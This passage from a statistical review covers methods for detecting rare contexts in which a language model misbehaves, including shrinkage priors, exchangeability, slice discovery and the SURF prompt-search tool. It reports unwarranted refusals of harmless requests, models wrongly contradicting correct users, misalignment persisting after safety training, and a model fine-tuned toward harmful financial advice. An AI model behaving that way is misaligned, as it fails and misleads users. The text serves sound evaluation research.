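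Xu and Bastani (2021) use "sparse heterogeneity" in a different sense in *Multitask Learning and Bandits via Robust Statistics*. They assume that every unit may deviate from a shared set of coefficients, but only in a few of them. They fitted a separate 77-feature model of diabetes risk to records from each of 13 hospitals, and found that no hospital differed detectably from the shared model in more than 8 features.

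The method first fits a separate regression for each unit and combines the results one coefficient at a time with a trimmed mean, which discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest values before averaging. It then refits each unit with LASSO, a form of regression that sets many terms to exactly zero by penalising their absolute size. Here the penalty applies to each unit's differences from the shared coefficients, so a unit keeps a shared value unless its own data clearly contradict it.

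A plain average would spoil the second stage. If each of 13 hospitals differs in 8 features, and mostly in different ones, the average absorbs a little of every difference and could be off in all 77 features, so that no hospital differs from it in only a few. Trimming removes the unusual hospitals separately for each feature. It fails for a feature in which many hospitals differ, but there can't be many such features. If each unit differs in at most 5 coefficients, then at most 25 coefficients can differ in a fifth or more of the units, regardless of the total number of coefficients.

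With *d* coefficients, *n* observations per unit and at most *s* differences, the total error of separate regressions is on the order of *d*/√*n*. With enough units, the two-stage method reduces this to about √(*sd*/*n*). For a unit with far less data than the others, the error is about *s*/√*n*, which hardly depends on *d*.

In the running example, trimming the top and bottom 5% of the 400 direct estimates gives a common rate of about 1.95%, compared with 2.1% for the plain average, because the four deviating contexts no longer raise it. The example has only one coefficient per context, so LASSO shrinks every deviation by the same fixed amount and sets any deviation smaller than that to zero. If the tester sets the amount to three standard errors, or 4.2 percentage points, a context with 6 cases goes back to the common rate and one with 12 cases gets an estimate of 7.8%. The second context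 stays visible, but its estimate is too low, and unlike the horseshoe's error, this gap doesn't shrink as the deviation grows.

The tester must set the trimming share and the penalty strength. The trimming share must exceed the share of units that differ in a given coefficient, so the tester has to assume an upper limit on how common deviations are.

### Limiting or varying the shrinkage

A much simpler remedy keeps ordinary shrinkage but limits how far it can move any estimate. Efron and Morris proposed this "limited translation rule" in the early 1970s. The tester chooses a maximum shift, such as one standard error, and moves the estimate only that far if the shrinkage formula gives a larger shift.

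In the running example, one standard error is 1.4 percentage points. Contexts with up to 4 cases get almost the same estimates as before, but a context with 12 cases now gets 10.6% instead of 5.3%. The typical error for deviating contexts falls from 6.8 percentage points to 3.5. For ordinary contexts it rises from 0.5 to 0.6, because the limit also keeps estimates high when a high count is due to chance. For example, a context with 6 cases gets 4.6%, which is further from its probable true rate than the 3.4% from ordinary shrinkage. Over all 400 contexts, the typical error still falls slightly, from 0.8 to 0.7.

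This rule doesn't estimate how many contexts deviate. The tester sets the maximum shift according to how much error they will accept for an exception, so it can't adapt if exceptions turn out to be very rare or very common. The horseshoe also limits how far an estimate can move, but that limit depends on τ, which the data help to determine.

Davis and Hector (2026), in *Heterogeneity-adaptive shrinkage estimation and inference for linear panel models*, shrink each group's estimate towards a common value, using a separate weight for each group. They choose all the weights together to minimise the estimated squared error. The common value is a weighted average in which groups that are shrunk less count for less. A group with a weight of zero keeps its direct estimate and has no influence on the others. The method needs no assumption about the share of groups that deviate.

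The tester must estimate the squared error from the same data. Davis and Hector prove that the standard estimate leads to too much shrinkage on average, and they add a correction. In a small simulation with three groups, the standard approach was less accurate than separate estimates in 9.3% of runs, compared with 2.2% for the corrected version.

In their closest case to a few large exceptions, 5 of the 20 groups were far from the other 15. Estimating each group separately gave a squared error of 10.4 (all errors here are multiplied by 100). A recent shrinkage method without group-specific weights barely reduced the error, to 10.3, while the adaptive method reduced it to 9.1. But the adaptive method's 95% intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, which makes them too unreliable for a tester to use in deciding whether a group deviates. Five groups in 20 is also a much larger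 share than 4 contexts in 400.

### When deviations are many and small

These researchers tested their methods on data such as earnings, cancer rates, hospital records and images of faces, but not on the behaviour of language models. The methods rely on a clear gap between ordinary and deviating units, and without such tests it is unclear how often behaviour rates have one.

Without that gap, a spike-and-slab prior can produce badly overconfident probabilities. Suppose again that the true rates of the 396 ordinary contexts vary around 2% with a standard deviation of one percentage point, but the tester still assumes they are identical. The tester would calculate that a context with 9 cases has an 85% probability of deviating, but only about 30% of such contexts would be among the four with a rate of 12%. Most of the others would be ordinary contexts with rates of around 4%. For a context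 with 12 cases, the tester would calculate a probability of over 99.9%, when the true figure would be about 90%.

Learning *q* from the data may not help. If there are many small deviations, the estimate of *q* can rise towards 1 while the slab narrows. The prior then becomes the normal prior of ordinary shrinkage, which hides the four large exceptions again.

The other methods fail differently. The horseshoe treats small deviations as noise, so it had the largest error on the maps where every area deviated. LASSO sets small differences to zero. If a unit differs in every coefficient, *s* equals *d* and Xu and Bastani's bound becomes *d*/√*n*, the same as for separate regressions. When differences are mild, Davis and Hector's method shrinks too much, and its 95% intervals covered the true value 91% of the time. With moderate differences, it was hardly more accurate than separate estimates.

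One fix is to replace the spike with a narrow distribution, so that ordinary contexts can differ a little. Early versions of the spike-and-slab prior also did this, though to make computation easier. In the example, a tester who knew how much ordinary rates vary would get the correct 30% and 90%. In practice, the tester would have to estimate that variation from the ordinary contexts without letting the exceptions inflate it.

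Morris suggests choosing the smallest deviation that matters in practice and calculating the probability that a hospital's true deviation exceeds it. He prefers this to testing whether a hospital deviates at all, because he thinks it unlikely that any sizeable share of hospitals have precisely the same underlying rate of surgical outcomes. In his illustration with 3,000 genes, about 63 have scores high enough to attract attention. Around 98% of those have some real effect, but only about 60% have an effect above the stricter of the two thresholds he tries. For behaviour rates, a tester could calculate the probability that a context's rate exceeds 4%, or whatever level would justify changing the model.

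## When may contexts be treated as exchangeable?

Ordinary shrinkage, the spike-and-slab prior and the horseshoe all give every context the same prior. In the example with 400 contexts, conversations about recipes and conversations about self-harm both get a 1% prior probability of deviating. This makes sense only if the tester has no information that distinguishes some contexts from the rest, a condition called exchangeability.

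### What exchangeability means

A tester's beliefs about *n* contexts form a joint probability distribution, which covers all the behaviour rates together. Let *p*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) be the probability density that this distribution gives to context 1 having the rate *a*₁, context 2 the rate *a*₂, and so on. The contexts are exchangeable if

*p*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) = *p*(*a*π(1), …, *a*π(*n*))

for every set of rates and every reordering π. In other words, shuffling the labels changes nothing. It follows that every context has the same prior distribution and that every pair of contexts is equally closely related.

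Exchangeability describes the tester's information, so two testers who know different things about the same contexts can reasonably disagree about whether they are exchangeable. It is also weaker than independence, because it allows results from some contexts to change what the tester expects of others. If the first 100 contexts all have a rate of 2%, the tester can conclude that deviations are rarer than expected and revise the prior for the other 300.

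In the 1930s, Bruno de Finetti proved that beliefs about an infinite sequence of exchangeable quantities always have the same form as a two-step procedure, which first picks a distribution *G* at random and then draws every quantity independently from *G*. The models used for shrinkage also have this form. The tester doesn't know *G*, but each context provides some information about it, so exchangeability justifies estimating one prior from all the contexts together. The theorem doesn't determine whether *G* is a normal distribution, a spike and a slab, or something else.

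For a finite number of contexts, the theorem is only approximately true. In the running example, suppose the tester knows that exactly four of the 400 contexts deviate, but not which. The contexts are exchangeable, but once the tester identifies one that deviates, the probability that any other does falls from 1% to 3 in 399, or about 0.75%. Independent draws from an unknown *G* can't produce this fall, because finding one deviation would make others more likely or leave their probability unchanged. With hundreds of contexts, the difference is too small to matter.

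### Exchangeable contexts don't have to be alike

Contexts can be exchangeable even if their behaviour rates differ. Suppose a tester knows that one of two contexts has a rate of 2% and the other 12%, but has no idea which is which. These contexts are exchangeable. They would stop being exchangeable if the tester had a reason to suspect that a particular one had the higher rate.

A sparse prior expresses the same kind of ignorance about many contexts. Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation*, about drug trials where researchers ask whether a treatment works differently in some groups of patients. They use a version of the horseshoe prior and interpret exchangeability as uncertainty about which groups respond differently. Under this interpretation, the groups that respond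 differently don't have to do so by similar amounts.

Some of the confusion comes from differing definitions. In one family of methods for clinical trials, two data sources count as "exchangeable" only if their means are exactly equal. *Relaxed MEMs* (Thomas and Kaizer, 2026) reports that critics have called this definition too strict. It rules out treating a context with a rate of 12% as exchangeable with one that has a rate of 2%, whereas de Finetti's definition can allow it.

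Pooling goes wrong when the tester could have said beforehand which contexts were likely to have higher rates or to resemble each other, but the prior leaves this out. The obvious variety of a language model's uses isn't in itself an objection to pooling.

### Known features and prior suspicions

Testers usually know a context's language, how long its conversations are and whether the model can use tools. Suppose that 100 of the 400 contexts involve tools and have an ordinary rate of 5%, while the other 300 have a rate of 2%. The overall average is then 2.75%, and ordinary shrinkage would estimate the rate in an average tool context at about 3.6% instead of 5%. Testing each context separately against a common rate of 2% would flag about three tool contexts for reaching the Bonferroni threshold of 10 cases, even though they are normal for contexts with tools.

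Testers also include some contexts because they already suspect them, as CrowdStrike did with Taiwan and Tibet. Suppose that 10 of 40 suspected contexts deviate, and 4 of the other 360. A single prior for all 400 contexts would put the probability of deviating at 3.5%, which is too low for the suspected contexts (25%) and too high for the others (1.1%). If the behaviour is known to occur in 2% of cases in typical contexts and 12% in deviating ones, and each group has its own prior, a context that shows the behaviour in 8 of 100 cases has a 97% probability of deviating if it was suspected and 49% if it was not.

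### Overlapping and nested contexts

A Portuguese conversation about medication belongs to both the medication context and the Portuguese context. Suppose the model misbehaves in 12% of conversations about medication and 2% of all others, whatever the language. If a fifth of the Portuguese conversations are about medication, the model will misbehave in 4% of Portuguese conversations, although the language has no effect.

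Overlap violates exchangeability because some pairs of contexts are more closely related than others. Python questions are also coding questions, so knowing the rate for Python helps a lot in estimating the rate for coding but very little in estimating the rate for recipes. Overlapping contexts may also share test conversations, so a few unlucky responses can raise several counts at once and look like independent evidence.

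One solution is to divide the conversations into combinations that don't overlap, such as Portuguese conversations about medication, but then each combination contains fewer conversations. Another is to include all the features in one regression. Wolbers and colleagues compare this "global" approach with "one-way" models, which analyse a single feature such as sex or region at a time. The global model places each patient in several groups at once and estimates all the effects together, so it can attribute a difference to one feature rather than another. This requires the stronger assumption that the effects of sex and region are exchangeable with each other.

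In the simulations, the global models tended to have a lower mean squared error and depended less on the choice of prior, but they had slightly more bias and their intervals missed the true value more often. Both kinds of model had lower squared error than separate estimates and were better at identifying a group in which the drug didn't work. That last result is encouraging, but a context that occurs 1 time in 400 is a harder case, because trials of this kind typically have 10 to 30 groups, and features such as sex and region divide the patients into a few large parts.

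### When small contexts are worse

Violations of exchangeability damage a search most when a context's sample size is related to its behaviour rate. Some contexts have few test conversations because they are rare in ordinary traffic. They may also be rare in safety training, which would make misbehaviour more likely. Testers also run few agent tasks because these are expensive, and in the experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, misalignment persisted on such tasks after safety training.

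Ordinary shrinkage moves estimates from small samples furthest. In the running example, the variance of the true rates is 0.000099. With 20 conversations instead of 100, the sampling variance rises from 0.000206 to 0.00103, and the weight on the direct estimate becomes

*w* = 0.000099/(0.000099 + 0.00103) ≈ 0.09

If 3 of the 20 conversations are bad, the direct estimate is 15%, but the shrunk estimate is about 3.2%. The table gives the shrunk estimates for the same observed rate in larger samples.

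| Bad conversations | Direct estimate | Weight *w* | Shrunk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 20 | 15% | 0.09 | 3.2% |
| 15 in 100 | 15% | 0.32 | 6.3% |
| 150 in 1,000 | 15% | 0.83 | 12.8% |

Even if all 20 conversations were bad, the estimate would be below 11%. Ordinary shrinkage therefore hides a context most when it is both rare and bad.

This also changes the ranking of contexts. Suppose that 40 of the 400 contexts have 20 conversations each, the rest have 100, and all four deviating contexts are among the 40. An ordinary context with 6 cases in 100 gets an estimate of 3.4%, so it ranks above the context with 3 cases in 20. Typically, five or six ordinary contexts would rank above it. Separate tests would instead rank 3 cases in 20 above 6 in 100, because the p-values are 0.7% and 1.5% respectively.

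The James-Stein guarantee doesn't justify the usual practice of shrinking small samples more, because it applies only when sampling variances are equal. *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models* (Morris and Lysy, 2012) explains that when the variances differ substantially, a guarantee of that kind requires the least precise estimates to move least. Shrinking small samples more makes sense only if the tester believes that sample size is unrelated to the true rate. Equal variances are also unusual. Morris had never seen hospital data with them, and to illustrate the James-Stein estimator he and Lysy picked 10 of 31 hospitals that happened to have similar numbers of patients.

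In a review of empirical Bayes methods in economics, Hull and Kolesár (2026), in *Shrink Responsibly*, prove that ordinary shrinkage lowers the average squared error if the units with extreme true values don't have larger standard errors than the others. If they do, it can still help, provided that no unit is too extreme. For any single unit, shrinkage increases the expected squared error when the true value is further from the average than

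√(2*A* + σ²)

where *A* is the variance of the true values and σ² the unit's sampling variance.

With the four deviating contexts among the 40 small ones, the running example meets neither condition. Shrinkage still cuts the average squared error by about two thirds, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. About four fifths of the remaining squared error comes from the four deviating contexts, where the typical error is 9.1 percentage points with shrinkage and 7.3 without it. Both estimates are poor there, but the shrunk estimate is almost always far too low, while the direct estimate is too high about as often as it is too low.

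Hull and Kolesár recommend letting the prior's mean and variance depend on the standard error. The tester can do this simply by grouping contexts with similar standard errors and estimating a separate prior for each group. If the tester pools the 40 small contexts only with each other, their average rate is 3%, the variance of their true rates is 0.0009 and *w* is 0.38. The context with 3 bad conversations in 20 then gets an estimate of 7.6% instead of 3.2%. But the tester estimates this variance from only 40 noisy contexts, so *w* could easily be much higher or lower.

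A tester can also check for the link directly. For schools in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, Hull and Kolesár tested whether the mean or spread of the schools' effects on test scores changed with the standard error. They found no significant relationship among elementary schools. Among middle schools, those with larger standard errors had clearly worse effects (p < 0.001), and allowing for this noticeably changed the shrunk estimates.

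For behaviour rates, the tester should base this check on the number of conversations in each context instead of the standard error. The standard error of a rate depends on the rate itself, so contexts with more bad conversations will have larger standard errors even at the same sample size. The check can also miss a serious problem. In the example, the 40 small contexts include all four exceptions and would show about 24 bad conversations in 800, compared with 16 if they were all ordinary. That difference would be significant at the 5% level only about half the time.

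### Regression on known features

When features predict the behaviour rate, the tester can shrink each context towards a regression's prediction instead of the overall average, as Fogliato and colleagues did. The Fay-Herriot model, a standard method for estimating averages in small geographical areas, works this way. The tester then only has to treat the residuals, the differences between each context's true rate and its prediction, as exchangeable, rather than the contexts themselves. In the tool example, the prediction would be 5% for contexts with tools and 2% for the others, and the tester would look for contexts whose rates are far from their own group's.

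Each feature uses up some data. In the James-Stein formula from earlier, *K* − 3 becomes *K* − *r* − 2, where *r* is the number of regression coefficients, including the constant. With 400 contexts and ten coefficients, it falls from 397 to 388, which hardly matters. With 15 contexts and the same ten coefficients, it falls from 12 to 3, leaving little basis for shrinkage.

Adding features to the prior may improve accuracy only slightly. When Hull and Kolesár added measures of a school's popularity, its students' earlier scores and the standard error of its estimate, the estimated squared error fell by only 4.5% compared with a prior that used no features. The gain was this small even though several of the measures predicted which schools were better.

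Regression can also hide the exceptions. If the four deviating contexts are the only ones in a certain language, a regression that includes language will predict a rate of 12% for them. Their residuals will be close to zero, so a search for large residuals will miss them. The tester should examine the regression coefficients as well as the residuals, and treat a large coefficient that is estimated from only a few contexts as a possible exception.

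Contexts can also differ in ways that their features don't explain. *Externally Controlled Trials* (Zhu, Izem and colleagues, 2026), which reviews trials that borrow patients from outside sources, distinguishes differences in recorded characteristics from differences in outcome that remain after adjusting for them. Regression removes only the first kind, and a deviating context often shows the second.

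A single extreme residual can distort the estimates for every context. Kurisu, Ishihara and Sugasawa (2021), in *Adaptively Robust Small Area Estimation*, prove that as one area's observation grows more extreme, the standard method stops shrinking the estimate for any area, because the extreme value inflates the estimate of *A*, which all areas share. For instance, if one of 400 contexts had a rate of 100% and the others 2%, *w* would rise to 0.92, and an ordinary context with 6 cases in 100 would get an estimate of 5.7%.

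Their alternative gives observations far from the prediction less influence on the shared parameters and shrinks them less. An extreme area then keeps its direct estimate while the others still benefit from pooling. A tuning parameter controls the strength of both effects. They choose it from the data so that the method reduces to the standard one when there are many areas and no outliers.

### Separate priors for families of contexts

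If a few features divide the contexts into natural families, the tester can give each family its own prior. Contexts are then partially exchangeable, which means the tester can swap labels within a family but not between families. All coding contexts could share one prior and all medical contexts another, each with its own common rate and probability of deviating. Suspected contexts could form their own family.

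Wolbers and colleagues use this approach in drug trials, with separate priors for how characteristics affect a patient's outlook and for how they change the drug's effect. The priors are separate because medical researchers often know which characteristics affect outlook but seldom know which ones change how well a drug works. If there is a strong reason to expect a difference, for example because a group has the biological marker that the drug targets, Wolbers and colleagues suggest leaving that effect unshrunk.

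A one-way model typically has only two to five groups, which is too few to estimate reliably how much the groups differ, so the result depends heavily on the tester's prior for that difference. A small family of contexts, such as five contexts with one exception, has the same problem. The tester can reduce this dependence by giving the families' parameters a shared prior, but this assumes that the families themselves are exchangeable.

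### Letting a context opt out of pooling

A tester may not know which contexts belong together. Some methods from clinical trials address this problem by using the data to determine whether to pool each unit with others. These methods come mostly from basket trials, which test one drug on several diseases at once and treat each disease as a separate "basket".

In the exchangeability-nonexchangeability model (EXNEX), basket *k* has probability *q*ₖ of drawing its log-odds of success from a normal distribution that all participating baskets share. Otherwise, it has a separate prior and borrows no information from the other baskets. Despite the name, baskets in this model are exchangeable in de Finetti's sense if they all have the same *q*ₖ and identical separate priors. A tester who suspects a particular context can lower its *q*ₖ, and the labels are informative only in that case. *A Bayesian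 Phase I/II basket design with robust information borrowing* (2026) adds an intermediate option, partial exchangeability.

EXNEX resembles a spike-and-slab prior in which the spike has some width. A small context seldom provides enough evidence to be treated as non-exchangeable. Suppose the rates of exchangeable contexts vary around 2% with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and those of non-exchangeable contexts have a beta prior with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 9 points. If the prior probability of being non-exchangeable is 1%, a context with 12 cases in 100 has about a 70% probability of being non-exchangeable, and its estimated rate is 9.9%. For a context with 3 cases in 20, the probability is only 10% and the estimate 4.2%. Raising the prior probability to 10% would raise the smaller context's figures to 56% and 8.8%. The result for a small context thus depends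 mostly on the prior probability, which the tester has to guess. *How to Add Baskets to an Ongoing Basket Trial with Information Borrowing* (2024) notes that there is often little or no information about this probability before a trial begins.

Simulations in *Systematic comparison of Bayesian basket trial designs with unequal sample sizes* (Schmitt and Baumann, 2024) show the same weakness. In one set, the drug worked in only one of five baskets, where 40% of patients responded compared with 15% elsewhere. EXNEX detected the effect 82% of the time when that basket had 30 patients, but only 24% of the time when it had 10. An ordinary hierarchical model did almost as well as EXNEX in both cases, partly because the researchers tuned each method for average performance over several patterns, which led them to give EXNEX a high probability of pooling.

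They also tested a method that limits how much a basket can borrow from a larger one. When the only basket with an effect had 10 patients, the method detected the effect 39% of the time, with slightly fewer false alarms than EXNEX. When that basket had 30 patients, the method detected the effect 76% of the time, less often than EXNEX, and produced more false alarms. The limit applies to each pair of baskets separately, so with 400 contexts, the other 399 could each contribute as much data as a small context has and together overwhelm its own data.

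A multisource exchangeability model compares different ways of pooling one main source with *H* others. It considers all 2^*H* combinations of the other sources that might share the main source's mean, weights each combination by its prior probability multiplied by how well it explains the data, and averages the results. This gives each of the other sources a probability of being "exchangeable" in the narrow sense of having the same mean as the main source. *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026) describes this probability as a measure of how much the analysis borrows from that source.

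These models borrow cautiously from small samples. In an example by Thomas and Kaizer, three sources have 30 patients each and identical observed means and variances, yet the main source borrows the equivalent of only about 20 of the other 60 patients. Thomas and Kaizer tested ways to relax this limit. One variant lowered the variance of the estimate by about a fifth when a second source had the same true success rate. But when the true rates were 50% and 83%, it lowered the share of 95% intervals that contained the true value from 92.5% to 69.2%. Borrowing more from small samples therefore does most harm when the tester should have left the source out.

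Another obstacle is the number of combinations, which with 399 other contexts would be about 10^120, far too many to compute. To avoid this, *A flexible Bayesian framework for individualized inference via adaptive borrowing* (2021) selects and groups sources before fitting the full model. In a simulation with 100 other sources, 60 of which matched the main one, its method borrowed about four times as much data as a method restricted to the ten best sources and had much lower error.

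## How can deviating contexts be found when nobody has listed them?

All the methods so far start from a list of contexts. But a tester who lists contexts by subject, for instance, will miss a cue in the format, such as a code template. The tester then has to search for the right way to divide the data, which researchers call slice discovery. A slice is a subset of the data that someone can describe, such as photos taken at night or prompts in very formal English.

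### Searching combinations of recorded features

An early system, Slice Finder, works on tables in which every example already has recorded features. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates it on a model that uses census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The model's average loss, a measure of error, was 0.35 for all 30,000 people but 0.56 for the about 400 with doctorates.

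Slice Finder defines a slice by one or more feature values, such as men in Germany aged 20 to 30. It compares the loss in each slice with the loss in the rest of the data and applies two tests. A significance test checks whether the difference could easily be due to chance. The effect size measures how large the difference is relative to the spread of individual losses:

effect size = √2 × (average loss in slice − average loss elsewhere) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

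Here σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of the individual losses inside and outside the slice. A slice has to pass both tests because, with enough data, even a trivial difference is statistically significant. Among the slices that pass, Slice Finder ranks those with fewer features and more examples higher.

The effect size suits rare behaviours less well. In the running example, a tester could give each bad conversation a loss of 1 and every other conversation 0. A context with a 12% rate would then have an effect size of about 0.40, conventionally between small (0.2) and medium (0.5), although its rate is six times the typical one. A tester who required a medium effect would miss all four exceptions.

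The search can also involve thousands of tests, since 20 yes-or-no features give 9,920 possible slices that use up to three of them. Slice Finder limits false discoveries with alpha-investing, in which each test uses part of an allowance for false-alarm risk and the allowance grows whenever a test finds a significant result.

### Clustering by content and error

Images and free text don't come with a table of features, so Domino, which Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) developed for images and medical recordings, uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an input, and similar inputs have similar embeddings. Domino groups inputs when their embeddings are similar and the model makes similar errors on them. Its embeddings place text and images in the same space, so it can then describe each group with a phrase whose embedding lies close to the group.

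Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings, each with a known slice of data on which the model did badly. They modelled these slices on real failures. For example, some models that detect collapsed lungs in X-rays rely on the chest drain that doctors insert as treatment, so they often fail on patients who don't have one. Domino found the known slice in only 36% of settings, though this was 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

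### Do people draw the right conclusions from a slice?

A group of failures is useful only if someone can work out what the failures have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (*Where Does My Model Underperform?*, 2023) tested this with 15 computer science students and a small model that recognised everyday objects. They produced 20 slices of images with Domino, 20 with another method, PlaneSpot, and 20 by picking the model's errors at random. For each slice, a student saw 20 images, with the model's errors outlined in red, and described the group on which the model seemed to do badly, such as broccoli on pizza.

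The researchers then collected up to 40 images that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was at least 20 percentage points lower than its overall accuracy on that kind of object. They found enough matching images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions. Among these, 73% of the descriptions for Domino were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The true figures may be somewhat lower, because the matching images came from the same collection that the methods had searched and could have included some of the original errors.

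A description that fitted the slice well was no more likely to be correct. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot slices. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the methods look for groups with many errors. Such a method can return the broccoli pizzas that the model missed and leave out the ones it recognised. Three students described each slice, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices.

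### How SURF searches for prompts

For language models, a search can also write new prompts instead of sorting existing ones. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a tool called SURF to do this. Post-training turns a model that only continues text into an assistant. Developers assemble post-training data from separate chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour, and the researchers argue that models also learn accidental patterns in those chunks.

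The tester gives SURF a description of a behaviour and when it is inappropriate, such as contradicting a user who is right. SURF also needs a list of prompt attributes, short descriptions such as "The query is in Russian". Murray and colleagues used a language model to extract these from the training prompts of Tülu 3, an open model with published training data.

In the first round, SURF draws up to five attributes at random and has a language model write a prompt that fits all of them. It typically does this 360 times. The model under test answers every prompt, and another language model grades the answers from 0 to 100, where anything above 70 is meant to be an unambiguous failure. SURF stores the highest-scoring prompts and gives each attribute *a* the weight

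*w*(*a*) = sum of the scores of all stored prompts that have attribute *a*

In the next round, SURF draws attributes in proportion to their weights. Suppose the stored prompts have scores of 90, 80 and 40. If the first two ask for a yes-or-no answer and only the third is in Russian, the yes-or-no attribute has a weight of 90 + 80 = 170 and the Russian attribute has a weight of 40, so SURF draws the yes-or-no attribute about four times as often. It adds the new prompts to the store, keeps the highest-scoring prompts there and repeats the process until the scores stop rising, usually after 5 to 15 rounds. A single search tends to settle on one kind of failure, so the researchers typically ran 15 searches in parallel and kept the top results from all of them.

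With SURF, the tester doesn't have to guess the context but still has to name the behaviour. The search is also limited by its list of attributes, which may lack cues that never occur in Tülu 3's training prompts. If a failure requires two attributes together and neither raises the score alone, SURF has to draw both by chance before the weights can steer the search towards them.

### What SURF found

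Murray and colleagues searched for five behaviours in six commercial models from late 2025 and in Tülu 3. The behaviours were writing unnecessary code, analysing a problem while ignoring the user's distress or other needs, using irrelevant mathematics, wrongly contradicting the user, and refusing a harmless request. For each search, the table gives the percentage of the 75 final results that were failures.

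| Behaviour | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 13 | 100 | 97 |
| Analysis | 12 | 91 | 39 | 63 | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Contradiction | 52 | 39 | 9 | 23 | 12 | 13 | 85 |
| Code | 28 | 15 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 47 |
| Mathematics | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 13 |

Some failures were strange. Haiku 4.5 replied that 5+8=13 was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. When a parent wrote that they had accidentally locked their son in his room, Opus 4.5 treated the message as a riddle. Sonnet 4.5 refused an ordinary programming request that contained words like "invoice" and "voucher".

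These percentages describe the 75 highest-scoring results of 15 searches, which together tried 27,000 to 81,000 prompts (5 to 15 rounds per search, with 360 prompts in each round), so they are not behaviour rates. Even without any weighting of attributes, 30,000 prompts with a failure rate of 1 in 400 would yield 75 failures, enough for a score of 100%. A grader that wrongly gave a high score to 1 harmless answer in 400 could produce the same score, so someone has to read what the searches return.

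The table is more informative about how hard failures are to find. The same search filled its results with unwarranted refusals for five of the models but found almost none for Opus 4.5, which suggests that such refusals were much rarer in that model. The low figures for mathematics are harder to interpret because, as Murray and colleagues note, models may handle mathematics better or SURF may be worse at finding mathematical failures.

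### Do the failures survive rewording?

A search that keeps the highest-scoring prompts could be selecting ones that scored high by chance. To check, Murray and colleagues took the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each one 20 times without changing its substance, and sampled 100 answers to every version. Apart from the search for misplaced mathematics, the average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent, and rewording lowered it only slightly.

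These failures are therefore reproducible. But the test used close variants of prompts SURF had already selected, so it doesn't show how often the model fails on other prompts with the same attributes. To find out whether a model wrongly refuses financial programming requests in general, a tester would need new requests of that kind, chosen without regard to the earlier failures.

The arithmetic failure shows how irregular the boundary between typical and deviating contexts can be. The researchers asked Haiku 4.5 about 2+5=7 in about 60 ways, 20 times each. It rejected the sum every time they asked "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" and never when they asked "Is it true that 2+5=7?" They saw no clear pattern in the wording, so the phrasings that trigger the failure would be hard to describe in a sentence.

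Murray and colleagues mostly tested the models without a system prompt. When they added the long system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, failures became much less frequent, though they didn't disappear.

### Tracing failures to training data

A companion tool, TURF, looks for the training examples behind a failure. In advance, a language model lists ten attributes of the prompt and ten of the response for every training example. TURF then sorts the prompt attributes into 25,000 groups of similar meaning. When a response fails, one language model lists its attributes without being told what was wrong with it, and another picks the ones most responsible for the failure. For each of these, TURF finds the 1,000 most similar response attributes in the training data and counts how often each group of prompt attributes occurs with them. The likely trigger is the attribute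 of the failed response's prompt whose group has the highest count.

For example, SURF found that Tülu 3 wrote unnecessary code when prompts used formal vocabulary. TURF linked this to the training data, where the most elaborate vocabulary was concentrated in coding exercises. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times, 85% of them in a single coding dataset.

The researchers also retrained models on altered data, because such correlations don't prove that the data caused the behaviour. Tülu 3 sometimes denied true claims, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Its training data contained about 250 examples in the same format that corrected false claims, such as a question about when James Watt invented the aeroplane. The model denied true claims less often when the researchers removed these examples or added ones that accepted true claims. Every version still rejected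 more than 90% of false claims.

This is good evidence that ordinary training, not only deliberate poisoning, can tie a behaviour to an unintended cue. But it comes from one open model, and outsiders can't repeat the analysis on commercial models because their developers don't release the training data. Tülu 3's later reinforcement learning strengthened some of these patterns and weakened others, but generally didn't remove them.

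### Comparing two models

A tester who doesn't know which behaviour to look for can compare a model with its predecessor and examine where they differ. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compares how well two models predict each word in a large collection of text. It combines an embedding of each word in its context with the probability each model gave that word, and feeds the result to a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks a representation into many simpler features, only a few of which are active at once. A language model then describes the words that activate each feature. For example, the larger models tested were better than the smaller ones at predicting archaic spellings and dialect.

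BehaviorBox can locate very specific differences, such as the word "were" in the phrase "if you were". But it measures how well models predict existing text, not how they behave toward users. It also uses the same data to find the features and to select the largest differences, so it probably exaggerates the size of those differences.

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of finding differences between two models' responses. In one, a language model reads pairs of responses and describes how they differ. The other uses a sparse autoencoder. Both started from responses to 1,000 real user prompts, and the researchers checked the proposed differences on 500 other prompts. For each difference, they recorded how often it appeared and, when it did, how often it pointed to the right model.

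One test compared a model with a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Both methods detected that the copy gave harmful advice. On the new prompts, this difference appeared in only 3.4% of the 500 cases (about 17), but it always indicated the right model when it did. A single score that combined frequency and reliability could rank such a rare but reliable difference no higher than a common and barely informative one.

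In another test, the researchers fine-tuned a model to assume that its user was female. Neither method detected this assumption. Few of the 1,000 prompts gave the model any reason to reveal it, and none of the model's responses did. A comparison on general prompts can therefore miss a behaviour if those prompts don't include the context that brings it out.

### Automated auditors

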